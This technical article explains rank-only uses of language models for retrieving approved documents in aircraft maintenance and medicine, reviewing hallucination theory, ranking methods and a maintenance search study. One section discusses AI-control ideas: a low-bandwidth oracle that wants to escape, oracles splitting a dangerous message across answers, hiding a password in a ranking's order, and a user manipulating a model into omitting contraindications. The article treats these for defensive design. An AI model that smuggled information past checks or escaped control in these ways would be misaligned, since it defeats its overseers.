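# Using language models only to rank retrieved documents in safety-critical work

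## Retrieval, ranking and invented content

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue almost any text it receives. LLMs can answer questions and write reports, but they sometimes produce false statements or cite documents that do not exist. This is a serious fault in aircraft maintenance, medicine and law, where people work from checked and approved documents. One remedy is a rank-only design, in which the model writes nothing to the user. It receives a short numbered list of approved items and returns only numbers, and ordinary software then displays the approved text in that order. The model can affect only which approved items the user sees and their order.

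### Why fluent text can be false

An LLM uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these steps, and none of them checks the text against a record of facts. The output can therefore be good English and still give a wrong value, such as "tighten to 54 newton metres" when the correct torque is 45.

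*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented content to what training rewards. The paper argues that, statistically, producing one token at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. As an example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth, to be given only if known, and in three attempts got three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from anything else in the training text.

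Their proof turns this into a lower bound. Take a mixture, half true statements and half plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage of training. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the date never appears in the training text, sorting valid statements from errors is close to random guessing, and the bound on written errors approaches 100%. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make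 no errors, but it would be useless as a model of language.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two more explanations from the literature: a proof that every LLM will hallucinate on some possible input, and evidence that human raters, whose judgments steer training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites more hopeful evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to ranking than to writing, meaning that the models' confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

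Giving the model documents to read does not remove the problem. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models with search, so it is relevant to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model writes an answer from retrieved text.

### Fabrication and selection error

Technicians at a hypothetical hospital repair infusion pumps using an approved collection, the fixed, version-controlled set of documents they are allowed to rely on. One pump keeps sounding its air-in-line alarm although the tubing holds no air. The right document explains how to clean the air sensor.

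Fabrication is displaying content that does not exist in the approved collection. For example, a system that writes its own answer might recommend a solvent that no document mentions, or cite a task number that nobody issued. A selection error is choosing an approved item that is wrong for the query, or ranking it too high. A system would make this error if it showed the technician the approved task for flushing air out of the tubing when this pump needs a different task.

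The two faults call for different defences. Software can detect fabrication without understanding pumps, by checking whether the text is in the collection. To detect a selection error, a person or program must judge what the query needs. Selection errors can do as much harm as fabrication, and can be harder for the user to notice because the wrong procedure still has a genuine title, number and revision date. A rank-only design defends against fabrication, but reducing selection errors requires better retrieval, better ranking and human checking.

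### From query to displayed list

Search systems of this kind usually work in two stages. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes these as a fast search over the whole collection, followed by a slower model that reorders the results. The retriever is the search step, which picks a short list of items, called candidates, from the approved collection for a query. The ranker is the language model that orders the candidates or selects some of them. The work is split this way because the ranker is too slow to run on the whole collection. MS MARCO, a common research collection, holds 8.8 million passages, and experiments on it typically give the ranker only the retriever's top 100.

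The two main kinds of retriever use keywords and embeddings. BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for each query word that a document contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents get no advantage from their length alone. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, an encoder converts every passage into an embedding in advance and converts the query in the same way when it arrives, and the retriever returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An embedding search can therefore match "bubbles in the line" with "air in the tubing", which share hardly any useful words.

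Suppose that the hospital's retriever returns five candidates. The software numbers them and builds this prompt:

```
Query: pump alarms for air in line, no air in tubing

[1] Flush air from the tubing after an air-in-line alarm
[2] Change the loudness of the air-in-line alarm
[3] Clean the air sensor when it alarms without air in the tubing
[4] Store unopened tubing sets
[5] Test the air sensor after replacing it

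Rank these tasks from most to least relevant to the query.
Return only their numbers, as a list.
```

The model returns `[3, 1, 5, 2, 4]`. Each number is an index, which stands for a candidate in the prompt and in the model's output. The software looks up which document it numbered 3, fetches the title from the approved collection, and does the same for the rest. The technician sees:

1. Clean the air sensor when it alarms without air in the tubing
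2. Flush air from the tubing after an air-in-line alarm
3. Test the air sensor after replacing it
4. Change the loudness of the air-in-line alarm
5. Store unopened tubing sets

The retriever had put the flushing task first, probably because it shares so many words with the query. The ranker corrected that. If it had returned `[1, 3, 5, 2, 4]`, the screen would have shown the same five approved titles with the wrong one on top.

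Comparing retrieval recall with Hit@k shows how many failures come from each stage. Retrieval recall is the share of queries for which the right item is among the candidates. Hit@k is the share for which it is among the first k shown. If the hospital tests 200 queries, the retriever finds the right task for 180, and the ranker puts it first for 150, then retrieval recall is 90% and Hit@1 is 75%. The ranker caused 30 of the 50 failures at the top position. In the other 20, the right task was not among the candidates, so no ranker could have put it first. Hit@k therefore cannot exceed retrieval recall. Hit@5 would be 90% in this example regardless of the ranking, because the screen shows all five candidates.

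### Four ways to rank

Researchers have found four ways to rank documents with an LLM. They differ in how many documents each prompt includes, and so in how many calls (a prompt and its response) they need.

In pointwise ranking, each prompt contains one candidate passage and asks whether it answers the query. Software then sorts the candidates by the probability the model assigns to "yes". Ranking 50 candidates takes 50 calls, which can run in parallel. But the scores have to be comparable across calls, which *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) notes is very difficult to achieve. Pointwise ranking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

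In pairwise ranking, the model judges which of two candidates is more relevant. Qin and colleagues query it twice per pair, with the order swapped, because the order can affect the answer. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs and so require 2,450 calls. A candidate earns a point for each pair it wins both times and half a point for each pair where the two answers conflict. Sorting algorithms that skip needless comparisons reduce the number of calls.

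In listwise ranking, which the pump example uses, the model receives all the candidates and returns their indices in ranked order. One call is enough if all the candidates fit into the prompt. Otherwise, software can have the model rank one window of candidates at a time, moving up from the bottom of the list. With windows of 20 and steps of 10, 50 candidates take four calls.

Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced setwise ranking in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*. The model picks only the best of a handful of candidates at a time, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from these choices. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead put all the remaining candidates into each prompt and ask for both the best and the worst. This fills the ranking from both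 ends, so ordering 50 candidates takes 25 calls.

The number of calls also depends on how much of the ranking the system needs. A permutation lists every candidate's index exactly once, in order. An ordered top five lists only five indices, and a single choice gives only one.

| Method | Full permutation of 50 | Ordered top five | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pairwise, each pair asked twice | 2,450 | 470 | 98 |
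| Listwise, all in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setwise, all remaining candidates in each prompt | 25 | 5 | 1 |

The two smaller pairwise figures apply when software moves the winner of each comparison up the list, making one pass for each place it has to fill.

The three outputs differ greatly in safety. A full permutation keeps the right item on the list, where a patient user can find it. A top five can leave it out, and a single choice gives the user nothing to compare. But few people will read down to the fortieth item, and listing 50 item numbers gives the model more chances to skip or repeat one.

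Fewer calls do not always mean less computing. With 100 candidates and three small open models, Li and colleagues found that their setwise method used about 250,000 tokens per query, against 9,300 for a listwise method that wrote the whole ranking in one call. The setwise method's full ranking scored only slightly higher, at 0.565 against 0.552 on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant documents the higher they are ranked.

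The best ranking method has depended heavily on the model. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues (2025) tested all four methods with Flan-T5-XXL, a small and by now old model, on the 2019 test set of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. The nDCG on the first ten results was 0.506 for BM25 alone, 0.643 for pointwise ranking, 0.660 for listwise, and about 0.71 for pairwise and setwise, both with an efficient sorting algorithm. Qin and colleagues could barely use listwise prompts with a model of similar age. Listwise ranking works better with short lists and newer models. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), listwise ranking of 15 engineering test cases agreed with a reference order slightly better than pairwise ranking did (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). It took one call instead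 of 105 and cost 2 cents instead of 47. For a short list of candidates and a capable model, listwise ranking is the obvious method to try first.

### RankGPT

RankGPT, the method in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), popularized asking a chat model to return only an order of identifiers. Its prompt contained numbered passages and instructions to give an output such as "[2] > [3] > [1]" without any explanation. Code then mapped the identifiers back to the passages. RankGPT used this format because earlier ranking prompts relied on token probabilities, which OpenAI's chat service did not supply at the time.

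The aim was better search, and GPT-4 achieved it on the 2019 TREC queries, with an nDCG of 0.756 for the first ten results against 0.718 for monoT5, a strong ranker trained specially for the task. Another experiment is more relevant to rank-only designs. The researchers collected 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release, such as which film won the 2023 Palme d'Or, and found 20 passages for each. Without search, none of the LLMs they tested could answer any of the questions. Yet GPT-4 ranked the passages with an nDCG of 0.905, against 0.846 for monoT5. A model can evidently recognise a relevant passage about something it could not have stated correctly, though 21 questions are a small sample.

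*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* did not propose RankGPT for safety reasons. It warns that using LLMs in critical decisions "may pose unspecified risks" and advises against using them to rank job candidates because of possible bias. Designers of later systems, including one for searching aircraft maintenance manuals, adopted the same output format so that users would not see text written by the model.

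## What an index-only output guarantees, and on what conditions

A rank-only design can rule out fabrication completely, even if the model is inaccurate or does not work at all. This is rare for software built around a language model.

### The proof

Number the candidates from 1 to n, and let t(i) be the stored text of candidate i.

1. The retriever takes candidates only from the approved collection, so every t(i) is in the collection.
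2. The validator, ordinary code that checks the model's output before anything appears on the screen, accepts only a list of integers from 1 to n.
3. If the validator accepts the list, the software displays t(i) for each integer i in it, and nothing else.
4. If the validator rejects the output, the fallback displays t(1) to t(n) in the retriever's own order.

Every displayed string is t(i) for some i, so it is in the approved collection. This does not depend on how the model chose its numbers. If a random number generator replaced the model, the ranking would be useless, but the screen would still show only approved text.

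In code, the whole mechanism takes a few lines:

```
def screen(output, candidates, collection):
    n = len(candidates)
    order = read_integers(output)     # None unless it is purely a list of integers
    if order is None or any(i < 1 or i > n for i in order):
        order = range(1, n + 1)       # fallback: the retriever's order
    return [collection[candidates[i - 1]] for i in order]
```

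Suppose the hospital's model returns `[3, 1, 5, 2, 4] Wipe the sensor with acetone`. The validator rejects this because it contains more than a list. It also rejects `[3, 9]` because there are only five candidates. It would accept `[2, 2, 2]`, and the technician would see the alarm-loudness task three times. That output would be useless, but the task would not be fabricated.

*Deterministic Quoting*, by the medical device design company Invetech, applies the same principle to quotations: the only way to guarantee that a model has not altered a text is to display a copy that never passed through the model.

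### Why a prompt guarantees nothing

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a system for searching aircraft maintenance manuals (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul). The system's prompt asks the model for only indices in JSON, a standard text format for data. The paper says this strict format prevents "content generation and hallucination", but a prompt cannot guarantee that, because the model can ignore it. Checking that the output is JSON would not be enough either, because `["Wipe the sensor with acetone"]` is valid JSON and the fallback Jo describes takes over only when the JSON is invalid. The lookup would keep that sentence off the screen, because no candidate has it as a number.

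Models sometimes ignore the format they are told to use. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a required format in the prompt and checked their outputs with code. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. The format included length limits and naming rules, which made it much harder to follow than a list of numbers, so a ranker should fail less often. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), a model had to return a permutation. Under 1% of responses were invalid with fewer than 16 candidates, but the share rose steeply with longer lists, where up to a third of queries needed a second or third call. At most 2.6% were still invalid after correction, and in those cases the software discarded the output and kept the ranking it already had.

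In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a well-designed system may stay secure even if its model is vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning text that the model treats as an instruction. They say that careful prompts and extra training offer no guarantees against it. In one of their designs, the model only chooses among predefined actions, much as a "switch" statement in a program selects one of several fixed branches.

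### Five conditions

The proof is only as good as its premises, and in a real system these can fail without anyone noticing.

The stored text must be a faithful copy of the approved document. Many manuals are available only as scans or awkward PDF files, and developers increasingly extract the text with vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. These models sometimes correct what they read. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of some words in English documents, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", and asked several systems to transcribe the pages. Traditional text-recognition programs and Gemini-3-Flash never restored the original spelling, but Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model made for transcription, did so for 59%.

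Manuals contain few scrambled words, but a model might assign an equally low probability to an unusual part number, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) argues from historical Uruguayan documents that a low average character error rate (CER) is little reassurance, because the few errors may be plausible inventions. If the extraction step turns 45 newton metres into 54, the software will display 54 and the proof will still hold. It is safer to take the publisher's digital text, extract it with a conventional program and compare the result with the original.

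The guarantee requires that no model write the titles, previews or summaries that users see. This condition is easy to overlook when a model wrote the text months before the query. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of answering clinicians' questions from hospital guidelines. In its baseline, an embedding search returns whole sections of a guideline, and no language model writes an answer. But an LLM had prepared those sections in advance, under instructions to copy the text exactly and add a title and a sample question. Unless code compares each section with the guideline, the baseline could display altered text. The titles and questions are harmless if the system uses them only for searching. In Jo's system, a vision-language model extracted the previews, so they too fall outside the guarantee, although technicians then open the certified manual.

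No explanation from the model may reach the user. Developers often ask for one because it helps them find faults. One of the *SafeLLM* prompts tells the model to choose a guideline and add a "rationale" of one short sentence. The rationale is harmless in a log file, but showing it next to the search result puts generated text where users look for a reason to trust the result. Invetech's system deliberately mixes exact quotations with the model's commentary. In a trial with 60 questions, every quotation was genuine, but the company recorded a 2% rate of invented content in the commentary.

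Each index must lead to the right item in its current revision. Programming languages often count from 0, while the pump prompt counts from 1. If a programmer forgets to subtract 1, the model chooses task 3, cleaning the air sensor, but the technician sees task 4, storing unopened tubing sets. The technician then has approved text for the wrong task, even though the model chose correctly. Other mistakes, such as sorting the candidates again after building the prompt, have the same effect. Invetech also mentions documents that share a name and collections that hold several revisions of one document. An outdated revision is worse than a mix-up because its text may no longer be in the approved collection, in which case the proof fails. The software should therefore keep the candidate list unchanged during each query and record a permanent document number and revision for every index.

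A system can have the model return permanent document numbers directly, but models sometimes make these up. Manda (2025), in *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, reports that ChatGPT produced identifiers for diseases and drugs that looked valid but did not exist. A lookup catches these because they match nothing. If the model returns small indices instead and writes 4 in place of 3, a lookup can't catch the error because 4 also matches a real candidate.

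Finally, the fallback must not generate text. Letting the model answer the question in its own words after the validator rejects an output would allow fabrication again, just when the model has made an error. The system can safely show the documents in the retriever's order, or ask the model again if the new output goes through the same validator. Any message the screen needs, such as "No ranking available", should be written by a person in advance.

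### How little the model can say

The validator also limits how much information the model can pass to the user. An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

| Output | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from 50 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Ordered top five from 50 | 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 ≈ 254 million | 28 |
| Full permutation of 50 | 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ | 214 |
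| Written answer of 200 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,300 |

The last figure is an overestimate, since most sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish. The figures for rankings assume that the validator also fixes the length of the list and rejects repeats. If it checked only that each number was in range, the model could return a list of about 590 numbers, which could carry as much information as the written answer. Every displayed string would still be approved, so the proof does not depend on these two extra checks.

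A model that can output only document indices cannot argue, so it cannot reassure a technician who has doubts or invent a reason to skip a test. If it picks just one of 50 documents, a reviewer could read every possible result for a query in advance. Nobody could read all 254 million possible ordered lists of five, although they all consist of the same 50 texts.

Choosing between "start the infusion" and "stop the infusion" takes one bit, and the wrong choice could kill someone, so the number of bits does not measure harm. The order of a list can also carry 214 bits, or almost 27 bytes, which is enough to hide a short password from everyone except someone who knows the code. An ordered top five carries only three and a half bytes per query.

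### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed limiting an AI to a list of answers before LLM-based chatbots existed. The paper considers an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The restriction is designed for a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would get people to release it. This "low-bandwidth" oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

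An answer can be safe because someone has vetted it or because it is too short to do damage. A rank-only design relies mainly on vetting. The displayed procedures may run to many pages, but people have checked them, so the weak point is the list of permitted answers. *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, an earlier sketch of the idea, says that if one of the permitted answers would set the AI free, the AI will select it. The hospital equivalent is an obsolete procedure that someone forgot to remove from the collection. A hostile model would pick that procedure, and other models might pick it by mistake.

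Armstrong and O'Rourke also show that safe answers can add up to an unsafe one. Suppose people trust no message longer than 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also want each oracle to optimize only for the reward for its current answer, because otherwise one oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

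A ranked list combines approved texts, but nobody has approved the combination. This matters little if the items are whole tasks that contain their own warnings, but it matters a great deal if they are single lines. For example, a model that ranks lines from pump repair documents could select "Restart the infusion" and leave out the line before it, "Check that no air remains in the tubing". The technician would then see a dangerous instruction that no document gives without the check. The size of the items is therefore a safety decision, and the smallest displayed unit should be safe to read alone.

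### What is not guaranteed

The proof does not guarantee that the displayed items are relevant. In *SafeLLM*'s most successful method, the model returns line numbers and code rebuilds the answer from the guideline, so fabrication is impossible if the stored text is sound. Three clinicians who reviewed its answers to 96 questions still judged four of the answers irrelevant.

Tests of other structured outputs confirm that a correct format is poor evidence of correct content. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the format can even hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that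 were well formed but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The loss of accuracy may be limited to small models, since enforcement barely changed the accuracy of the three larger models that *The Structured Output Benchmark* tested with it.

The result may also be incomplete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by highlighting passages in its leaflet. All the highlighted text comes from the leaflet, but a manipulative user could persuade the model not to highlight the contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient must not take the medicine. Honest users can lose information too. In *SafeLLM*, the prompt for line numbers included an instruction to select any line the model was unsure about, and clinicians found minor omissions in 8.3% of the answers and no major ones. This cautious prompt also led to unnecessary material in 29% of answers.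 A different prompt, which had the model copy out the smallest safe set of sentences, led to major omissions in 16.7%. Neither method could select information that was missing from the stored text, so an answer about discharging patients with kidney stones lacked the criteria on stone size, which were in a separate table.

Nor can the software tell whether the approved document is correct. If the manufacturer printed the wrong torque, a perfect copy will repeat it.

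Even a correct and complete procedure can be dangerous in the wrong situation. Jo notes that aircraft manuals contain tasks with nearly identical titles, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal", and that the search system does not account for the aircraft's configuration. A technician could open a genuine, current procedure and follow every step correctly on an aircraft it does not apply to.

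## A complete example: searching aircraft maintenance manuals

The manuals for an airliner often run to tens of thousands of pages, and a technician has to find the right task in them before starting work. Most manuals use a numbering system from the Air Transport Association (ATA). *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the three parts of an ATA number stand for a system, a subsystem and a unit. For example, 32 is the landing gear, 32-41 is the brake system and 32-41-31 is the gear brake. Page ranges separate removal, inspection and other kinds of work. In an example from Jo, a technician goes through five levels, with more than fifty options along the way, to reach a single brake task.

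Jo writes that technicians spend up to 30% of their working time searching for the correct procedure, a figure that comes from a European research project called TATEM. The project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, gives 30% as an estimate of how much of their time line mechanics spend "trying to access information to diagnose and rectify failures". Because that is an estimate and covers more than searching manuals, it is uncertain how much time technicians spend searching manuals.

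### How the search works

Jo's system runs alongside the airline's official manual viewer, which the airline may not modify. Once for each revision of the manual, software joins each task's chapter titles and task title into one string, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal", and computes the string's embedding. Jo leaves out the procedure because its wording changes much more often than the titles do. This saves work at each revision, but the search can use only a task's name and place in the manual.

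A query passes through these steps:

1. The retriever finds the 50 tasks whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.
2. Software writes a prompt containing the query and each candidate's ATA number, chapter path and title.
3. The ranker returns indices in JSON.
4. If the output is not valid JSON, the software falls back on the retriever's order.
5. The technician sees a list of tasks and can preview their text.
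6. The technician opens the chosen task in the official viewer, using its task number.

In *CAMB*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models on civil aviation maintenance. The models favoured text with a similar meaning but had limited accuracy in retrieving the right facts, which is a good reason to add a ranker in this field.

Jo's appendix gives the prompt and an example, which looks like this in condensed form:

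```
Query: airworthiness limitations task precautions

[1] STANDARD PRACTICES > Airworthiness Limitation Precautions
[2] FLIGHT CONTROLS > Aileron - Inspection
... 48 more candidates

Choose the 5 most relevant and return their numbers as JSON.

Output: {"selected_items": [1, 4, 2, 5, 3]}
```

Jo describes this step as re-ranking the candidates, but the prompt limits the output to an ordered list of the best five of 50. The technician never sees the other 45 unless the software adds them back. The model also has to fill all five places, even if only one task fits. In the example output, an aileron inspection comes third for a query about airworthiness precautions. The prompt has no option for cases where none of the candidates fits.

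### The synthetic benchmark

Jo first tested the system on the task lists of two Boeing 737 manuals, which contain 8,229 tasks. The Aircraft Maintenance Manual (AMM) covers jobs such as removal and inspection, and the Fault Isolation Manual (FIM) helps technicians trace the cause of a fault. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 49,643 queries from task and chapter titles. They included full sentences and keywords, and many contained deliberate typing errors. The only correct answer to each query was the task it came from.

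With Llama 3.3 70B as the ranker, Hit@1 rose from 60.65% to 79.24% and Hit@5 from 85.34% to 91.64%. The gains varied greatly with the type of query:

| Queries | Hit@1, embeddings only | Hit@1, with ranker | Hit@5, embeddings only | Hit@5, with ranker | Gain in Hit@5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.65% | 79.24% | 85.34% | 91.64% | 6.30 |
| AMM, correctly spelled | 66.94% | 79.23% | 90.59% | 91.75% | 1.16 |
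| AMM, misspelled | 49.29% | 76.76% | 78.84% | 88.96% | 10.12 |
| FIM, correctly spelled | 66.91% | 78.06% | 89.49% | 93.05% | 3.56 |
| FIM, misspelled | 59.88% | 82.96% | 82.69% | 92.89% | 10.20 |

Much of the gain in Hit@5 comes from misspelled queries. For correctly spelled ones, BM25, a keyword method, had a Hit@5 of 87.57% on the AMM and 90.26% on the FIM, within about four points of the full system. Its scores fell to 63.38% and 73.63% on misspelled queries. A technician who spells correctly and reads five titles would therefore gain little from the language model. Technicians make typing errors, especially in gloves or on a small screen, but an ordinary spelling corrector, which Jo did not test, might have provided some of the same benefit. The ranker helped more at the top of the list, where it added 11 to 12 points even for correctly spelled queries.

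On the FIM, the ranker put the right task first more often for misspelled queries (82.96%) than for correctly spelled ones (78.06%). The typing errors are unlikely to have helped. GPT-4o wrote the misspelled queries separately instead of adding errors to the existing ones, so the two sets probably differ in more than spelling, and comparing them gives only a rough idea of how typing errors affect the ranker.

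Jo also varied the number of candidates in the prompt. These are the results for the largest and smallest of the six rankers:

| Candidates | Llama 3.3 70B, Hit@1 | Llama 3.3 70B, Hit@5 | Qwen3-4B, Hit@1 | Qwen3-4B, Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.11% | 88.18% | 69.31% | 87.83% |
| 20 | 77.92% | 90.35% | 71.83% | 89.77% |
| 30 | 78.65% | 91.16% | 72.02% | 90.52% |
| 40 | 79.08% | 91.49% | 72.40% | 90.89% |
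| 50 | 79.24% | 91.64% | 72.58% | 91.02% |

Going from 10 candidates to 20 raised Llama's Hit@5 by 2.17 points, while going from 40 to 50 raised it by only 0.15. More candidates also mean more wrong titles that the ranker could rank above the right one. With Qwen3-8B, a model of intermediate size, Hit@1 fell from 76.52% to 76.41% when going from 40 to 50 candidates.

Llama's top five lacked the right task for 8.36% of queries, or about 4,150. Jo does not report retrieval recall for the 50 candidates, so we can't tell how many of these failures came from the retriever. Recall must have been at least 91.81%, because that was the Hit@5 of the best ranker, Qwen3-32B. All six rankers had a Hit@5 between 90.38% and 91.81%, although the largest has more than 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that missing candidates and ambiguous titles were the main limits on Hit@5. If so,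 replacing these older models with a current one would not raise Hit@5 much.

Jo concludes that models with 4 to 8 billion parameters are good enough. Jo chose Hit@5 as the main measure because technicians routinely compare five to ten similar tasks. The conclusion is reasonable if technicians always read five titles, but a hurried technician may take the first plausible one. Qwen3-4B put the right task first 6.66 percentage points less often than Llama did, and 10.27 points less often on misspelled AMM queries. Even with Llama, another task came first for about one query in five. Some of those tasks may have been acceptable alternatives that the benchmark counted as wrong, but the scores do not separate these from selection errors.

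The queries were probably also easier than real ones. GPT-4o had access to the correct task's title when it wrote each query, and although its instructions discouraged copying the whole title, it sometimes came close. For the task "Wing Dry Bay Tank Vapor Seal – Leak Check", it wrote a query about how to do a leak check on the wing dry bay tank vapor seal. A technician who had only noticed a smell of fuel would not know to name that seal.

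Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, studied this problem in 77,004 queries that eight models wrote for general web searches. About 7.4% of the queries' meaningful concepts seemed to come from the answers, because they appeared in relevant documents but not in the description of the searcher's situation or in any human query. Telling the models to avoid such concepts did not eliminate them. These concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results, which is reassuring, but Jo's method gives the query writer far more of the answer. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that real queries tend to be shorter than synthetic ones. Short queries caused trouble when Jo tested the system with people.

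### The study with technicians

Jo gave each of ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline, with one to ten years of experience, the official titles of ten AMM tasks and asked them to search for each task in their own words, once in English and once in Korean. The collection held 7,834 tasks, all with English titles. An embedding model that handles both languages retrieved the candidates, Qwen3-8B ranked them, and the screen showed ten. The published prompt specifies only five, and Jo does not explain the difference. The technicians opened the tasks as PDF pages in a mock-up of the airline's viewer and recorded whether they had found the right one.

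| | English | Korean | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task in the top five | 88.7% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Right task in the top ten | 95.9% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Mean time | 14.2 s | 22.2 s | 18.0 s |

The percentages cover 197 searches, although ten people searching for ten tasks in two languages should have made 200. Jo's earlier preprint reports 200, and neither version explains the difference. The figures imply 97 English searches and 100 Korean ones. If the three missing searches were failures, the English success rate would drop to 93%, which would not change the overall conclusion.

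Jo gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.0% to 94.1% for the overall top-ten rate. This treats the 197 searches as independent, but they involved only ten people and the same ten tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. Jo also says that the 90.9% top-ten rate confirms the benchmark's Hit@5 of 91.64%, but Hit@5 counts only the first five results. The technicians' top-five rate was 86.3%, while Qwen3-8B had a Hit@5 of 90.81% on the benchmark. The technicians' searches were somewhat harder than GPT-4o's, though the use of Korean and a different embedding model may account for part of the gap.

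The study's greatest weakness is that the participants already knew the answer. They had read the official title, which probably influenced how they worded their searches, and they only had to check whether it was on the list. In the 18 searches where it was missing from the top ten, they could tell. A technician who starts from a symptom, such as landing gear that will not retract, has no title to check against and might accept the most plausible result. The study therefore cannot show how often people would choose a wrong task, which is the main danger left in a rank-only design.

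The time savings are also uncertain. Jo reports that searching took 95.3% less time for experienced technicians and 98.1% less for juniors. Jo compared the new search times with the participants' own estimates of how long they take now (6.35 minutes on average) and how long they took early in their careers (15.41 minutes). Jo used estimates because the airline's viewer could not record times. The new times came from a quiet test without the pressure of a waiting aircraft. They also appear to leave out failed searches, since the English and Korean means average to 18.0 seconds only if we count just the 179 successful ones. Ha and colleagues repeat the 98% figure without mentioning that it depends on participants' memories.

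An 18-second search is still probably much faster than working through five levels of a manual. But a job often requires more than finding one task. *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a job on one Airbus A320 electrical connector that involved 62 references to the maintenance manual and 11 service bulletins. Jo's system searches for single tasks and does not gather everything such a job needs, which Jo leaves for future work.

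### Searches that failed

Some technicians typed very short queries. One entered "l2 ceiling pnl remove" to find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal", using L2 to mean the second door on the left. Another typed "apu fuel drain mast" for "APU Fuel Feed Line Shroud Drain Mast Installation". The second query leaves out the words that distinguish this task from others and does not mention installation, so even an expert could not be sure which task the technician meant.

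Korean queries failed for a different reason. Many English aviation terms have no standard Korean equivalent, so technicians either translate them or spell out their English sounds in Korean letters. A search for a Korean phrase meaning "emergency escape slide cover" found "Escape Slide Pack and Cover Removal". Another search, which used a phonetic spelling of "escape slide" followed by the Korean word for "replacement", failed. The word "replacement" also changed the request, because replacing a part is a different task from removing it.

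On the benchmark, the system repeatedly confused tasks that had nearly identical titles but different procedures. For example, some cleaning tasks differed only in their tools, steps or stage of maintenance. Neither the retriever nor the ranker had access to the procedures, so even a more capable model could only have guessed. Adding part of each procedure to the search would help, but Jo would then have to update the embeddings more often.

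The system does not account for which aircraft the technician is working on. This would matter most at repair companies. Avers and colleagues note that these companies must use documents specific to each aircraft's owner and registration number, even for aircraft of the same type.

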